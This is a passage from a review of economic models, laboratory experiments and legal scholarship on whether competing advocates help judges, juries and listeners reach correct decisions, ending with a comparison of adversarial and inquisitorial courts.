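The arbitrator has to know which party is better informed, and if he is wrong about that, he can do worse than if he had investigated by himself. The comparison also favors the hearing because, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note, Shin gives the two advocates two independent chances to learn something and the investigator only one. An investigator who could see everything Ann and Bob had found would know the owner in 93% of cases and decide correctly in 96.5%. The hearing therefore beats an investigator with average information, but not one who sees what each party found.

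### Paying people to look for evidence

Ann and Bob both want the painting, so nobody has to pay them to search for evidence, but an official who hires investigators has to give them a reason to work. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in *Advocates* (1999) that investigators are easier to motivate if each one looks for evidence on only one side.

In the model in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. Evidence for only one policy justifies choosing it. If she gets evidence for both or for neither, she keeps the status quo. She can see the evidence but can't write an enforceable contract about it, so she has to make pay depend on her final decision.

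Suppose each search costs the investigator 1 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. If she hires one investigator, she can't pay him when she keeps the status quo, because he could earn that by doing nothing. So she offers a bonus if she chooses A or B. If he searches for evidence on one policy, he earns the bonus 40% of the time. If he searches on both, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The second search adds only 8 percentage points to his chance, because the evidence it finds may cancel what he already has. The bonus must therefore be at least 12.5 to cover the cost of the second search, so he receives at least 6 on average for work that costs him 2.

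The decision-maker can instead hire two advocates and pay each one only if that advocate's policy wins. When both search, each wins 24% of the time, so a bonus of about 4.2 is enough to cover the cost of searching on average. She gets the same two searches for an average total payment of 2.

If each search has a 60% chance of success, no payment based on the decision alone would make the single investigator search on both sides. He would earn the bonus 60% of the time by searching on one side and only 48% by searching on both.

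The single investigator who has found evidence for A also has a reason to hide evidence for B, because it would cost him his bonus. An advocate for A has the same reason to hide it, but the opposing advocate is looking for it. In the version by Beniers and colleagues, nobody can hide evidence, and an advocate searches only for evidence she would want to show. Real advocates can also find evidence they don't want to show, as the plaintiff with eight unused valuations illustrates.

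The argument relies on investigators who care about pay and whose pay depends on the decision. A judge or civil servant who takes pride in getting the answer right might look for evidence on both sides for a flat salary, as might someone whose reputation will suffer if the truth comes out later. Dewatripont and Tirole give a reason to prefer advocates when the alternative is an investigator who is bored or motivated only by money, as some but not all investigators are.

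A further problem arises if the advocate for A finds evidence early. The advocate for B can then at best restore the status quo, and she will stop searching unless that earns her something. But paying her for the status quo sometimes rewards her for idleness. Beniers and colleagues show that having the advocates search one after the other reduces this waste, because the decision-maker can base the second advocate's pay on what the first found. But this either slows the decision or reduces the amount of searching. They compare searching in turn to European budgeting, in which spending ministries first argue for more money and the finance ministry then looks for cuts.

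### Stretching the interpretation

Even when everyone has seen the same hard evidence, the parties can disagree about what it means. *Adversarial Decision-Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a trial in which each litigant proposes an interpretation and the court picks the one the evidence supports better.

Suppose the best interpretation supports damages of 100. If the court can always tell which of two interpretations is better supported, a plaintiff who claims 130 will lose to a defendant who offers a more plausible 90. The plaintiff can beat 90 with a still more plausible figure, and so on, until both propose 100. The court only has to rank two interpretations that others have worked out, without finding the best one itself. Designers of AI debate hope that a weak judge can do something similar.

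If a court sometimes misjudges which side's interpretation is more likely, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. A more extreme claim is less likely to win, but the side making it gains more if it does. When the two sides face different trade-offs, their exaggerations don't cancel, and the court's decisions on average favour the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This bias shrinks as the court gets better at judging or as the evidence grows. Competition therefore helps most when the judge is good at comparing arguments.

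### Tullock's charge of waste

The economist Gordon Tullock thought adversarial procedure was worse than inquisitorial procedure because the parties duplicate each other's work and spend money misleading the court. In most disputes about facts, at least one side pays for arguments that make the decision worse.

Tullock also devised a simple model of contests that shows how spending can escalate. Two parties fight over 100, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their combined spending. Each does best by spending 25 when the other does the same, so the lawyers receive half of what the parties are fighting over. Each party would have the same even chance of winning if both spent only 1, but a party that cut back alone would be more likely to lose.

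Truth can have an advantage in such a contest without reducing the kind of waste Tullock had in mind. If each unit the true side spends is three times as persuasive as a unit the other side spends, both sides spend 18.75 and the true side wins 75% of the time. It would win just as often if both spent a tenth as much.

This calculation assumes that spending only persuades. If spending also uncovers evidence, as in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, cutting it could make the judge less accurate. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) found that adversarial procedure reaches any given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still thought inquisitorial procedure might be better overall, because the state can control what an inquisitorial court spends on investigation. Adversarial spending depends largely on the parties'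 wealth, which can lead to too little justice for some people and large inequalities between rich and poor parties.

Emons and Fluet (2009) answer Tullock differently. In their model, two parties know the true amount of damages, and either can exaggerate. Testifying has a fixed cost *c*, and exaggerating by an amount *d* costs a further *d*²/2, since experts charge more the further they depart from the truth. The judge knows all this and allows for it.

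If only the plaintiff testifies, the judge's award rises by 1 for every 1 that she adds to her claim. She exaggerates until adding more would cost her as much as it adds to the award, which happens when she has overstated the truth by 1. The judge subtracts 1 and awards the correct amount. The exaggeration gains her nothing, but an honest claim would get her too little, because the judge would subtract 1 from that as well.

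If both parties testify, the judge averages their claims, so each claim has half as much influence. The plaintiff then overstates by 0.5 and the defendant understates by 0.5. Because the cost of a misstatement rises with the square of its size, these two together cost 0.25, compared with 0.5 for the larger misstatement a single party would make. The second party also pays the fixed cost *c*, so hearing both costs less in total if *c* is below 0.25.

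In this model, competition doesn't improve accuracy, because the judge learns the truth with or without it. Competition only lowers the cost of learning the truth. The result also requires the judge to know exactly how much each party will exaggerate. A judge who believed a lone plaintiff's claim would award 1 too much, but a judge who naively averaged two opposed claims would still be right.

Letting the parties testify in turn could remove the exaggeration. The plaintiff gains nothing by overstating her claim if the defendant will respond with an understated one. Emons and Fluet concede that the parties could just as easily keep exaggerating as before, since both patterns are stable. They left out punishments for perjury because prosecutions are rare and slanted testimony is common.

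### When showing the truth is expensive

Presenting honest evidence costs money, and a party will not pay for it if the likely gain is too small. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2011) first considered parties who know the true damages and can either prove them or stay silent. If the judge expects damages of 50 and proof costs 10, the plaintiff will present it only when the true figure is at least 60, and the defendant only when it is 40 or less. Between those figures, both stay silent and the judge awards 50. A plaintiff whose true damages are 57 therefore receives 7 too little, because proving the full amount would cost her 10.

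This saves money on cases where the error would be small. An inquisitorial judge in the same model must decide whether to order testimony without knowing the true figure. If she cares very little about accuracy, she does better by ordering none, and if she cares a great deal, by ordering one party to testify every time. In between, leaving the choice to the parties is better. When exaggeration is possible but expensive and the fixed cost of testifying is low, the inquisitorial judge does better however much she cares about accuracy, because she can order both parties to testify, which keeps their exaggerations small.

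Emons and Fluet (2016) found in *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* that a judge may do better by refusing to hear one party. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and proving it costs 10. If the judge hears both sides, the parties stay silent when the figure is between 40 and 60. If she bars the plaintiff, she takes the defendant's silence as a sign that the figure is high and awards 90. The defendant then proves any figure below 80 and stays silent above that.

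Both silent ranges are 20 wide, but in most disputes middle values are more common than extreme ones, so a silent range near the top would contain fewer cases. The judge learns the truth more often from one party with the burden of proof than from two who can both stay silent without hurting their case. The same rule would work very badly if the defendant could forge his evidence, since nobody would contradict him.

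### An opponent who can afford to lie

The judge in Emons and Fluet's 2009 model can undo every exaggeration because she sets an amount and can predict the parties' lies. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) studies a reader who must make a yes-or-no choice after hearing from one or two biased news sources. The sources know the truth and can misreport it, but larger lies carry larger penalties.

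Suppose a newspaper wants its reader to support a new road. The road's true net benefit is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and she would support it only if the benefit were at least zero. The newspaper cares enough about the road to report +3 when the truth is −3, but not enough to tell a bigger lie. It can then report +3 whenever the truth is between −3 and 3. Those values average zero, so the reader is just willing to support the road, and she makes a mistake whenever the true benefit is between −3 and 0.

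A more sceptical reader can protect herself by demanding a higher figure before she supports a road. The worse the road is, the harder it is for the newspaper to reach that figure, so she supports fewer bad roads. In the extreme case, she learns almost everything from the one newspaper, and adding a competitor could make her decisions worse.

This makes it hard to say what competition does, since its effect depends on how sceptical the reader is when there is one source and how the sources behave when there are two. Sanesi and Vaccari deal with the problem by using the same rule about how readers interpret unexpected reports to choose the outcome in both cases. They take their account of two-source competition from Vaccari (2023), where both sources tell the truth when the facts are clearly on one side and sometimes lie when the true benefit is close to zero.

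On this comparison, a second source with the opposite bias helps the reader if it would lose enough by lying. It can then expose the first newspaper's exaggerations but rarely misleads her itself. She also does better with two sources when they have opposite biases and would lose equally by lying. If the second source would lose little by lying, adding it isn't guaranteed to help, because she may swap one set of mistakes for another. An anonymous account with no reputation to lose is therefore a less useful opponent than a newspaper that would have to print a correction, even if both are equally hostile to the road.

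Better decisions by the reader don't always increase the total gain to everyone affected. If the road would bring the newspaper's owner a large profit and leave the reader slightly worse off, misleading her could increase their combined gain. Most people would not consider this a good reason to mislead her, but it matters to economists who judge a policy by the total gain.

### When added competition cannot reduce information

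Competition can also lead advocates to produce less information. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe two drug companies, each of which can run a trial that shows which patients its drug helps. Each drug has a 20% chance of working for any patient. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them.

If neither company runs a trial, each sells to 25% of patients. If only one does, its share falls to 20% and its rival's rises to 40%, because some patients learn that its drug won't help them and switch to the rival's. If both run trials, each sells to 34%. Both the companies and the patients would be better off with two trials than with none, and a cartel would run both. But when the companies decide separately, each does better by not running a trial, whatever the other does, so neither runs one and patients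 don't learn whether the drugs would help them.

The outcome changes if each company can test the other's drug, since each would be happy to reveal its rival's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise from this to show that competition is guaranteed never to produce less information than collusion, whatever the advocates want, if and only if, given what the others have revealed, each advocate can alone bring about any feasible outcome that is more informative. They call such an environment "Blackwell-connected".

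The condition fails in the brake memo case, because the driver cannot reveal what is in the manufacturer's files. It also fails in any dispute where each side can investigate only its own affairs. Competition will therefore reduce information in such disputes for some combinations of interests, though not necessarily all.

Directly opposed interests can help bring out the truth. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, assume that whatever one side gains the other loses, and that each can commission any independent study it likes. Each side could commission a study that settles the question, so neither will accept an outcome worse for it than the truth coming out. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that either. If the judge remained uncertain, at least one side could usually gain by commissioning another study, so in nearly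 all cases the truth comes out completely. The result fails when the sides can choose from only a very limited set of studies.

Both models assume that studies cost nothing, that their results are public, and that the judge understands them all. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the advocates choose at the same time. If they took turns, each might withhold something helpful to their own case for fear of provoking the other into revealing something worse. In Emons and Fluet's courtroom model, however, taking turns could discourage exaggeration.

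The table sets out the main assumptions and results, starting with those most favourable to competition between advocates.

| Model | Evidence and judge | Opposed advocates compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgrom and Roberts | Hard evidence; for every fact, a party who has it gains by showing it | One advocate | Even a naive judge learns everything; a sophisticated, well-informed judge may need only one advocate |
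| Ravindran and Cui | Free public studies; one side's gain is the other's loss | Partial revelation | Full revelation in nearly all cases, unless the available studies are very limited |
| Froeb and Kobayashi | Each side selects from costly evidence; naive, biased jury | A decision with full information | The same decision, if both sides produce evidence |
| Shin | Parties may have nothing to show; the arbitrator draws inferences from silence | An arbitrator who investigates and is on average as well informed | Opposed parties are better |
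| Dewatripont and Tirole | Searching is costly; pay depends on the decision | One investigator | Two advocates search more, or cost less |
| Froeb and colleagues | Everyone knows the evidence; the parties dispute its meaning | The best interpretation | Correct if the court ranks interpretations perfectly; otherwise it can lean towards the more extreme side |
| Emons and Fluet (2009) | Lies cost money; the judge corrects for them | One party | Equally accurate; cheaper if the fixed cost of testifying is low |
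| Sanesi and Vaccari | Lies cost money; the reader makes a yes-or-no choice | One biased source | Better for the reader if the added source's lies are costly enough |
| Emons and Fluet (2016) | Hard evidence that is costly to present | One party, with the other barred | Some facts typically stay hidden; barring one party can help |
| Gentzkow and Kamenica | Free public information; advocates may want anything | Collusion between the advocates | Never less informative if each can supply whatever is missing; otherwise competition can reduce information |

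## Do competing speakers help people decide correctly in experiments?

Experimenters can tell two opposed speakers the right answer, pay one to help the listeners and the other to mislead them, and count how many listeners decide correctly. One pessimistic prediction from economic theory is that if both speakers offer only cheap talk (statements that cost nothing to make and prove nothing), a listener who can't tell which of them is on her side should ignore both and decide alone.

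### A friend and an enemy

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested this prediction with 324 university students. The students had 60 seconds to answer each two-choice maths problem from the SAT, an American college admissions test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two students at random, showed them the correct answer, and had them advise the others. One speaker gained 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other speaker's pay was the reverse. The listeners knew that one speaker gained from their right answers and the other from their wrong answers, but not which was which.

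In the basic version, the speakers could say only "a" or "b". Other versions added fines for lying, a check in which the experimenters replaced any lie with the correct answer, or an exchange of reasons. The table shows the estimated change in a listener's chance of answering correctly, compared with that of students who worked alone.

| What the speakers could do | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
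| State an answer (leaving out problems where both told the truth) | +14 |
| State an answer, with a $1, $5 or $15 fine for lying | +51, +50, +56 |
| State an answer, with a 50% chance that the experimenters correct lies | +23 |
| The same, with a $1 or $2 fine for any lie they catch | +46, +40 |
| State an answer, with the experimenters correcting every lie | +54 |
| The same, with a $1 or $2 fine for every lie | +58, +60 |
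| Exchange reasons, free or at $1 a turn | +44, +43 |

A 60-point gain is possible only if students working alone were right at most 40% of the time on a typical problem. They could score below the 50% expected from guessing partly because blank answers counted as failures.

The 14-point gain could just about be due to chance. Most of the benefit of bare competition came from problems where both speakers told the truth, which added another 37 points. Listeners seem to have followed a simple rule of believing any answer that both opponents gave. The rule worked because both speakers lied about the same problem only twice.

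Agreement between the friend and the enemy is informative. Suppose the friend tells the truth 95% of the time and the enemy 30% of the time, independently of each other. They agree on the right answer in 28.5% of cases and on the wrong one in 3.5%, so when they agree, a listener who believes them is right about 89% of the time. When they disagree, she learns nothing unless she can work out which one is the friend.

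It is less clear why an enemy would ever tell the truth. If the friend is honest and the listeners trust agreement, an enemy who agrees reveals the answer, while one who lies at least leaves them unsure. So the rule of thumb is useful only while some enemies make mistakes or dislike lying, and competition may weaken that dislike. In an experiment with repeated rounds, competition crowded out speakers' aversion to lying (Minozzi and Woon, 2012, *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*).

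The fines worked surprisingly well, and a $1 fine increased truth-telling about as much as a $15 fine. A speaker with 11 listeners could gain at most $5.50 from them, so lying always lost money under the $15 fine but could still be profitable under the $1 fine. This is encouraging for courts, where perjury penalties are uncertain. But a speaker who is afraid to lie isn't really arguing the other side, and when the experimenters corrected every lie, they were giving listeners the answer. These versions show that people follow advice they have good reason to trust, but not that truth wins a dispute.

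The experiment in which speakers exchanged reasons is a much better test of argument. Each speaker had up to three turns and could choose from a list of sound and unsound reasons or write new ones. The listeners then read a transcript. One speaker, the "friend", always told the truth and the other, the "enemy", always lied, so the listeners could never rely on the two agreeing. The listeners still did far better than students working alone. The experimenters chose the speakers at random and gave them equal turns, so neither side had a systematic advantage in skill or resources. This is fairly direct evidence that truth has an advantage.

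The experiment doesn't show that opposition helped, because no participants read reasons from only one speaker. The gain might have come from reading a correct explanation, whether or not an opponent disputed it.

### Weaker listeners and harder problems

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) breaks down the same results by the listeners' skill and the difficulty of the problems. It measures success by average earnings, up to 50 cents per problem.

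Competition by itself did not help the less skilled students, the half with lower SAT maths scores. They earned about 7 cents a problem, compared with 9 cents for less skilled students working alone. When the speakers exchanged reasons for free, the less skilled listeners earned 27 cents and the more skilled ones 34 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. Argument had apparently allowed the less skilled students to nearly catch up, though even some of them had scored higher than 87% of test-takers.

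The difficulty of the problem mattered more. On easy problems, which most students could solve alone, free reasons raised listeners' earnings from 25 cents under bare competition to 45 cents. On hard problems, reasons did not help, and listeners earned 12 cents with them and 13 cents without them. If nobody left an answer blank, 45 cents would mean listeners were right 95% of the time, and 12 cents would mean 62%.

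Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that on hard problems most listeners couldn't follow the reasons, or that the exchange turned into accusations of lying. The speakers knew the answer and the honest one could explain it, but the explanation did little to help listeners, who had only a minute to check it. Argument helped most on problems that listeners could often have solved on their own.

### Two speakers against one

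Comparing two speakers with one is a better test of whether to invite a second speaker than comparing two with none. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024) made this comparison in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, with 192 students at the University of Trento. They played in groups of three for 30 rounds. In each round a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually close to zero, and one player had to guess whether it was positive or negative. The other two players knew the number. One earned 800 points more if the guess was "positive", and the other earned 800 more if it was "negative". They could report any number in the range, but lost about 8 points for each unit of difference between their report and the true number. In half the groups, only one of the two could report.

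In an experiment by Albertazzi and colleagues, decision-makers were right 72.2% of the time with one speaker and 74.0% with two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Each of the two speakers spent about as much on misreporting as a lone speaker did, so total spending per group rose from 86 points a round to 182. A correct guess earned the decision-maker 400 points, so the improvement, if real, was worth about 7 points a round to her, while the speakers spent an extra 96 trying to persuade her. The researchers see this as partial support for Tullock's complaint that opposed parties waste money on misleading the court.

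Trusting opponents when they agree worked here too. The decision-maker was right 95% of the time when both reports had the same sign, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, when one was positive and the other negative. The overall figure of 74% implies that the two reports agreed in sign in a little over half the rounds. On average, decision-makers who heard competing speakers were about as accurate as they would have been with a single speaker.

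In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017) found something similar when lying carried no penalty. In their experiment in Hong Kong, the speakers saw a number between 0 and 100, and the decision-maker tried to choose a figure as close to it as possible. One speaker wanted her to choose a figure 10 too high, and the other wanted one 10 too low. In other sessions, they wanted figures 20 too high and 20 too low.

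With biases of 10, the decision-maker's typical error was about 9.7 after hearing two speakers and 11.6 after hearing one. With biases of 20, it was 17.5 with two speakers and 19.6 with one. The error was smaller with two speakers in both cases, but neither difference was statistically significant. There were only four independent sets of participants in each arrangement, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

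Because the biases were equal and opposite, listeners could have done very well by averaging the two messages. But those who received conflicting messages sometimes ignored both and chose 50, the best guess for someone with no information. Battaglini and colleagues call this the confusion effect. With biases of 20, about 11% of choices were within half a point of 50, although the true number was that close to 50 only 0.5% of the time. People who heard one speaker chose 50 less often because they tended to follow his advice, which carried some information even when it was biased.

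Letting the second speaker respond to the first doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Minozzi and Woon (2019), speakers sent their messages in turn, and listeners did no better with two speakers than with one, whether the speakers' biases were aligned or opposed. The speakers exaggerated in a simple way, which the listeners recognised and adjusted for. Listeners learned more than theory predicts in every version, so a lone speaker had already told them a good deal and a second had less to add.

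Discounting exaggeration is harder when listeners don't know how biased each speaker is. In an earlier experiment by Minozzi and Woon (2016), two speakers with private biases sent messages at the same time. At first they revealed more than theory predicts, but they exaggerated more over time and communication broke down. Albertazzi and colleagues describe the overall outcome as close to full revelation, a much more favourable reading. That may fairly describe the average, but the trend matters more for professional advocates, who have had years of practice at exaggerating.

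### When a second speaker does help

Competition helps most clearly in experiments where speakers cannot lie. In *Disclosure of information under competition*, Sheth (2019) gave each speaker a number from 1 to 5, which the speaker could reveal or withhold but not misstate. Listeners earned more when they guessed the number accurately, and speakers earned more when the guess was high. In the competitive version, two speakers had separate numbers, and the speaker the listener preferred was three times as likely as the other to be the one paid.

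Speakers revealed a 2 in 25% of cases without competition and 41% with it. For a 3, the rate rose from 71% to 85%. Listeners earned more as a result, but they became no better at guessing what silence meant. A perfectly sceptical listener would treat silence as a 1, but real listeners guessed too high both with and without competition. Competition helped them by leaving them fewer silences to interpret. Sheth (2021) kept this conclusion in the published version.

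Sheth's speakers were sellers with separate products, like two restaurants deciding whether to display their hygiene ratings, so they weren't contradicting each other. Agranov and colleagues (2023) also studied sellers with separate products, but theirs could lie about quality. Albertazzi and colleagues report that competition made those sellers lie more often and made buyers more trusting, which left everyone worse off. The contrast with Sheth suggests that competing for customers brings out the truth only if something prevents the competitors from lying.

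Two speakers who take opposite sides can also help if they cannot falsify their evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) asked listeners to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a box of three red and seven blue balls. A speaker who wanted the listener to guess "red" chose one of three detectors. The first was always right, the second identified every red ball but also labelled 20% of blue balls red, and the third showed nothing. The listener saw which detector the speaker had chosen and what it showed.

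A listener would be right 70% of the time by always guessing blue and 86% of the time by following the biased detector. Adding a second speaker, who wanted the listener to guess blue and had a detector biased the other way, gave listeners more information and raised their earnings. Most of the extra information came from the second detector. The first speaker became somewhat more candid but still chose the biased detector most often, although theory predicted that he would choose the perfect one. This didn't hurt him, because his opponent didn't always respond well, and when the opponent did, the listener didn't always notice.

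A second speaker can also help when a question has two parts. Suppose a town is planning a road. A builder wants it to be expensive but doesn't care where it goes, while a landowner wants it near his land but doesn't care what it costs. The town can trust the builder about the route and the landowner about the cost. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) found that listeners learned more from two speakers than from one in a simple problem of this kind, even though both speakers could lie without penalty. *Communication with multiple senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested more complicated versions, where listeners had to work out whom to trust about what, and they usually didn't learn everything the speakers knew.

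These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of their different results, but speakers' ability to lie probably explains much of the difference. A second speaker added real evidence when speakers could only withhold or select it, but often added only a contradiction when they could lie about a single fact. The baseline also matters, because Boudreau and McCubbins compared two speakers with none, while the other studies compared two with one.

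The negative results also come from experiments in which the speakers could not explain anything. In Trento and Hong Kong, each speaker sent a number, and the listener could check it only against the other speaker's number. This resembles hearing two witnesses contradict each other about what they saw, so it is a poor test of what happens when one person points out a mistake in another's reasoning.

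### When one right person is enough

Psychologists who study group problem-solving have tested that more directly by letting people argue as much as they like about a problem with a known answer, without assigning sides.

David Moshman and Molly Geil, in *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), used a logic puzzle called the Wason selection task. A person sees four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. She is asked which cards she must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number on the back of the E or a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could.

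Only 9% of students working alone solved the problem, but 15 of 20 groups of five or six did. At the individual rate, only about 40% of groups that size would include someone who could solve it alone. Since 75% of the groups succeeded, some must have worked out the answer together rather than adopting it from a member who would have solved it alone.

*DeliData* (2023), by Georgi Karadzhov, Tom Stafford and Andreas Vlachos, reports similar results from a much larger sample, 500 online group chats about this kind of card problem. In 64% of them, the group found a better solution than its members had found separately. In 44% of the groups that finished with the correct answer, no member had solved the problem alone.

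In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested whether groups do well simply because the most confident person gets her way and confident people happen to be right. One of their puzzles goes roughly like this: a married man is looking at a woman, and she is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say there is no way to tell, but the answer is yes. If the woman is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, a married man is looking at her.

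Trouche and colleagues gave people working alone an argument against the answer they had chosen, without indicating how confident its author was. Many who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly anyone who had been right switched to a wrong one. In the example of the two judges who each heard a hundred disputes, this corresponds to a large *a* and a *b* close to zero. Argument of this kind will make almost any audience more accurate, even one that is already usually right.

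Logic puzzles are unusually favourable to truth. Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis explained why in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks* (1986). Demonstrability is the degree to which a correct answer can be shown to be correct to someone who did not find it. Laughlin and Ellis gave four conditions for it:

1. The group agrees on a system for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
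2. There is enough information to find the answer.
3. Members who are wrong understand enough to recognise the right answer when they see it.
4. Members who are right have the ability, time and motivation to show that they are.

All four conditions held for the mathematical problems they studied, and one correct member was usually enough for the whole group to answer correctly. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins". The SAT problems that Boudreau and McCubbins's listeners failed to solve were also mathematical, but a weak student with 60 seconds may not meet the third condition. Whether an answer can be demonstrated therefore depends on the audience and the time available as well as on the question.

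### When nobody can prove the answer

As an answer becomes harder to demonstrate, a correct member needs more allies. On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, someone who is right may need another member to back her up. On matters of judgment, the majority usually prevails. The effect on accuracy can be very large. Suppose the members of a five-person group each have the same chance of being right before they talk, independently of one another:

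| Correct members the group needs | Group's accuracy if each member has a 30% chance | Group's accuracy if each member has a 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 99.8% |
| Two | 47% | 97% |
| Three | 16% | 84% |

When most people start out right, all three kinds of group do better than a typical member. When most people start out wrong, a group that can recognise a proof is right 83% of the time, while a group that follows the majority is right 16% of the time. Discussion in the majority-following group would make an average member less accurate than deciding alone, even if everyone argued honestly.

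Groups can also miss the right answer when their members together have enough information to prove it. Garold Stasser and William Titus, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), asked groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but only 18% did when the experimenters divided the facts so that each member knew only some of his merits. Members mostly discussed facts they all knew already and didn't share the ones that would have changed their minds.

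An advocate for the neglected candidate would have had a reason to look for those facts. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, provides some evidence for this. In the experiment, 135 groups of three chose between four job applicants. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong applicant hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose the best applicant more often, even when all three had started with a wrong choice. However, unlike a lawyer with a client, those members were defending their own first impressions and were free to abandon them.

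## Do adversarial courts find the truth more often than inquisitorial ones?

Nobody has shown that adversarial courts find the truth more often than inquisitorial courts, or the reverse. In experiments, which procedure works better depends on who knows about the decisive fact. Studies of lawyers and expert witnesses have found serious weaknesses in the adversarial trial, but they don't show that an inquisitorial court would have decided the same cases more accurately.

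### How each procedure tests a disputed fact

In an adversarial procedure, the tradition in England, the United States and other common-law countries, the parties find and present the evidence. In an inquisitorial procedure, usual in continental Europe and Latin America, a judge or other official directs the search for evidence and the questioning.

Suppose a driver is on trial for killing a pedestrian, and a cyclist saw whether the light was red. In an inquisitorial court, the cyclist is a witness for neither side. The judge has a file that summarises what the cyclist and the other witnesses know. At the trial, she asks him to tell his story in his own words and interrupts only to clarify a point or bring him back to the subject. Then she questions him, partly to find out how reliable he is. The lawyers can ask more questions when she has finished, but by then she has heard most of what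 he knows. Damaska (1975), in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision*, adds that a lawyer who coached the cyclist beforehand would come dangerously close to committing a crime.

In an adversarial court, one side calls the cyclist as a witness. If it is the prosecution, he and the prosecutor will often have gone through his testimony in the prosecutor's office. In court he answers narrow questions instead of telling a story. The defence lawyer then cross-examines him, trying to show that he is unreliable or to get testimony that helps the defence. The prosecutor may re-examine him afterwards to repair the damage. The jury listens in silence. A judge may ask questions, but she knows nothing about the case in advance, so she has trouble thinking of good ones.

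Real courts mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedure. Shari Diamond and Hans Zeisel, in a 1977 review of the book *Procedural Justice*, point out that European courts also have opposing lawyers, who suggest most of the evidence. Parisi (2002), in *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation*, cites two specialists in civil procedure who found that judges in the inquisitorial tradition depend heavily on the parties for evidence. Common-law judges can start their own inquiries but rarely do. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) write that American procedure has historically had inquisitorial features. German law has allowed lawyers to cross-examine witnesses since 1877, but in practice they don't.

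Countries also differ in whether they use juries, what evidence they admit, and whether the parties can agree to leave a fact out of the case, so any comparison between two countries' courts also reflects these differences. Damaska thinks several of them matter more than who asks the questions.

### What each side argues

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known argument for the adversarial trial. A judge who investigates has to form a theory of the case early, because otherwise she wouldn't know what to ask. She may then give too much weight to whatever fits the theory. Fuller called this the tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". If two advocates do the investigating, she can wait to form a theory until she has heard the best version of each side. Damaska accepts that investigating judges face this danger, but he thinks their awareness of it reduces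 it somewhat.

A more common argument, in line with Dewatripont and Tirole's model, is that two opposed lawyers will look harder for evidence than a neutral investigator.

Critics answer with Frankel's complaint that lawyers' skills work as well against honest witnesses as against dishonest ones. John Langbein, a legal historian, argued in *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985) that Germany avoids the worst problems of American litigation by having judges investigate the facts. German lawyers still propose evidence and argue about the law, but they have little chance to coach witnesses or shop for a helpful expert.

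Opposed lawyers can also leave out facts that help neither side. If two business partners sue each other over a missing payment, both may keep quiet about hiding the income from the tax office, even if that explains where the money went. Parisi quotes Damaska's later description of a trial as a world lit by "two narrow beams of light".

Defenders of adversarial trials mostly emphasise the search for evidence and protection from judges who decide too soon, while critics emphasise what lawyers do to evidence once they have it. Both could be right, so the answer depends on which effect is larger.

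### Do lawyers with a client search harder?

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973), Lind, Thibaut and Walker tested the claim about searching for evidence by having 104 first-year law students act as lawyers in a case about a bar fight. A man named Zemp had knocked down his friend Adams, who then stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the court had to decide whether the stabbing was lawful self-defence.

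The students bought facts from the experimenters with points, and each fact required more points than the one before. Half the students worked for a client and expected to earn more if he won. The others were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The experimenters also controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured her side.

Students with a client searched harder than students helping the court only when the facts were against the client. In that case they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups didn't reliably differ. Pairs of opposed lawyers also didn't present more facts in total than pairs who both assisted the court.

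But opposed lawyers changed the balance of the facts that reached the judge:

| Share of facts favouring each side, as found | Shown by two lawyers with clients | Shown by two lawyers assisting the court |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | About 50–50 | About 50–50 |
| 25–75 | About 36–64 | About 25–75 |

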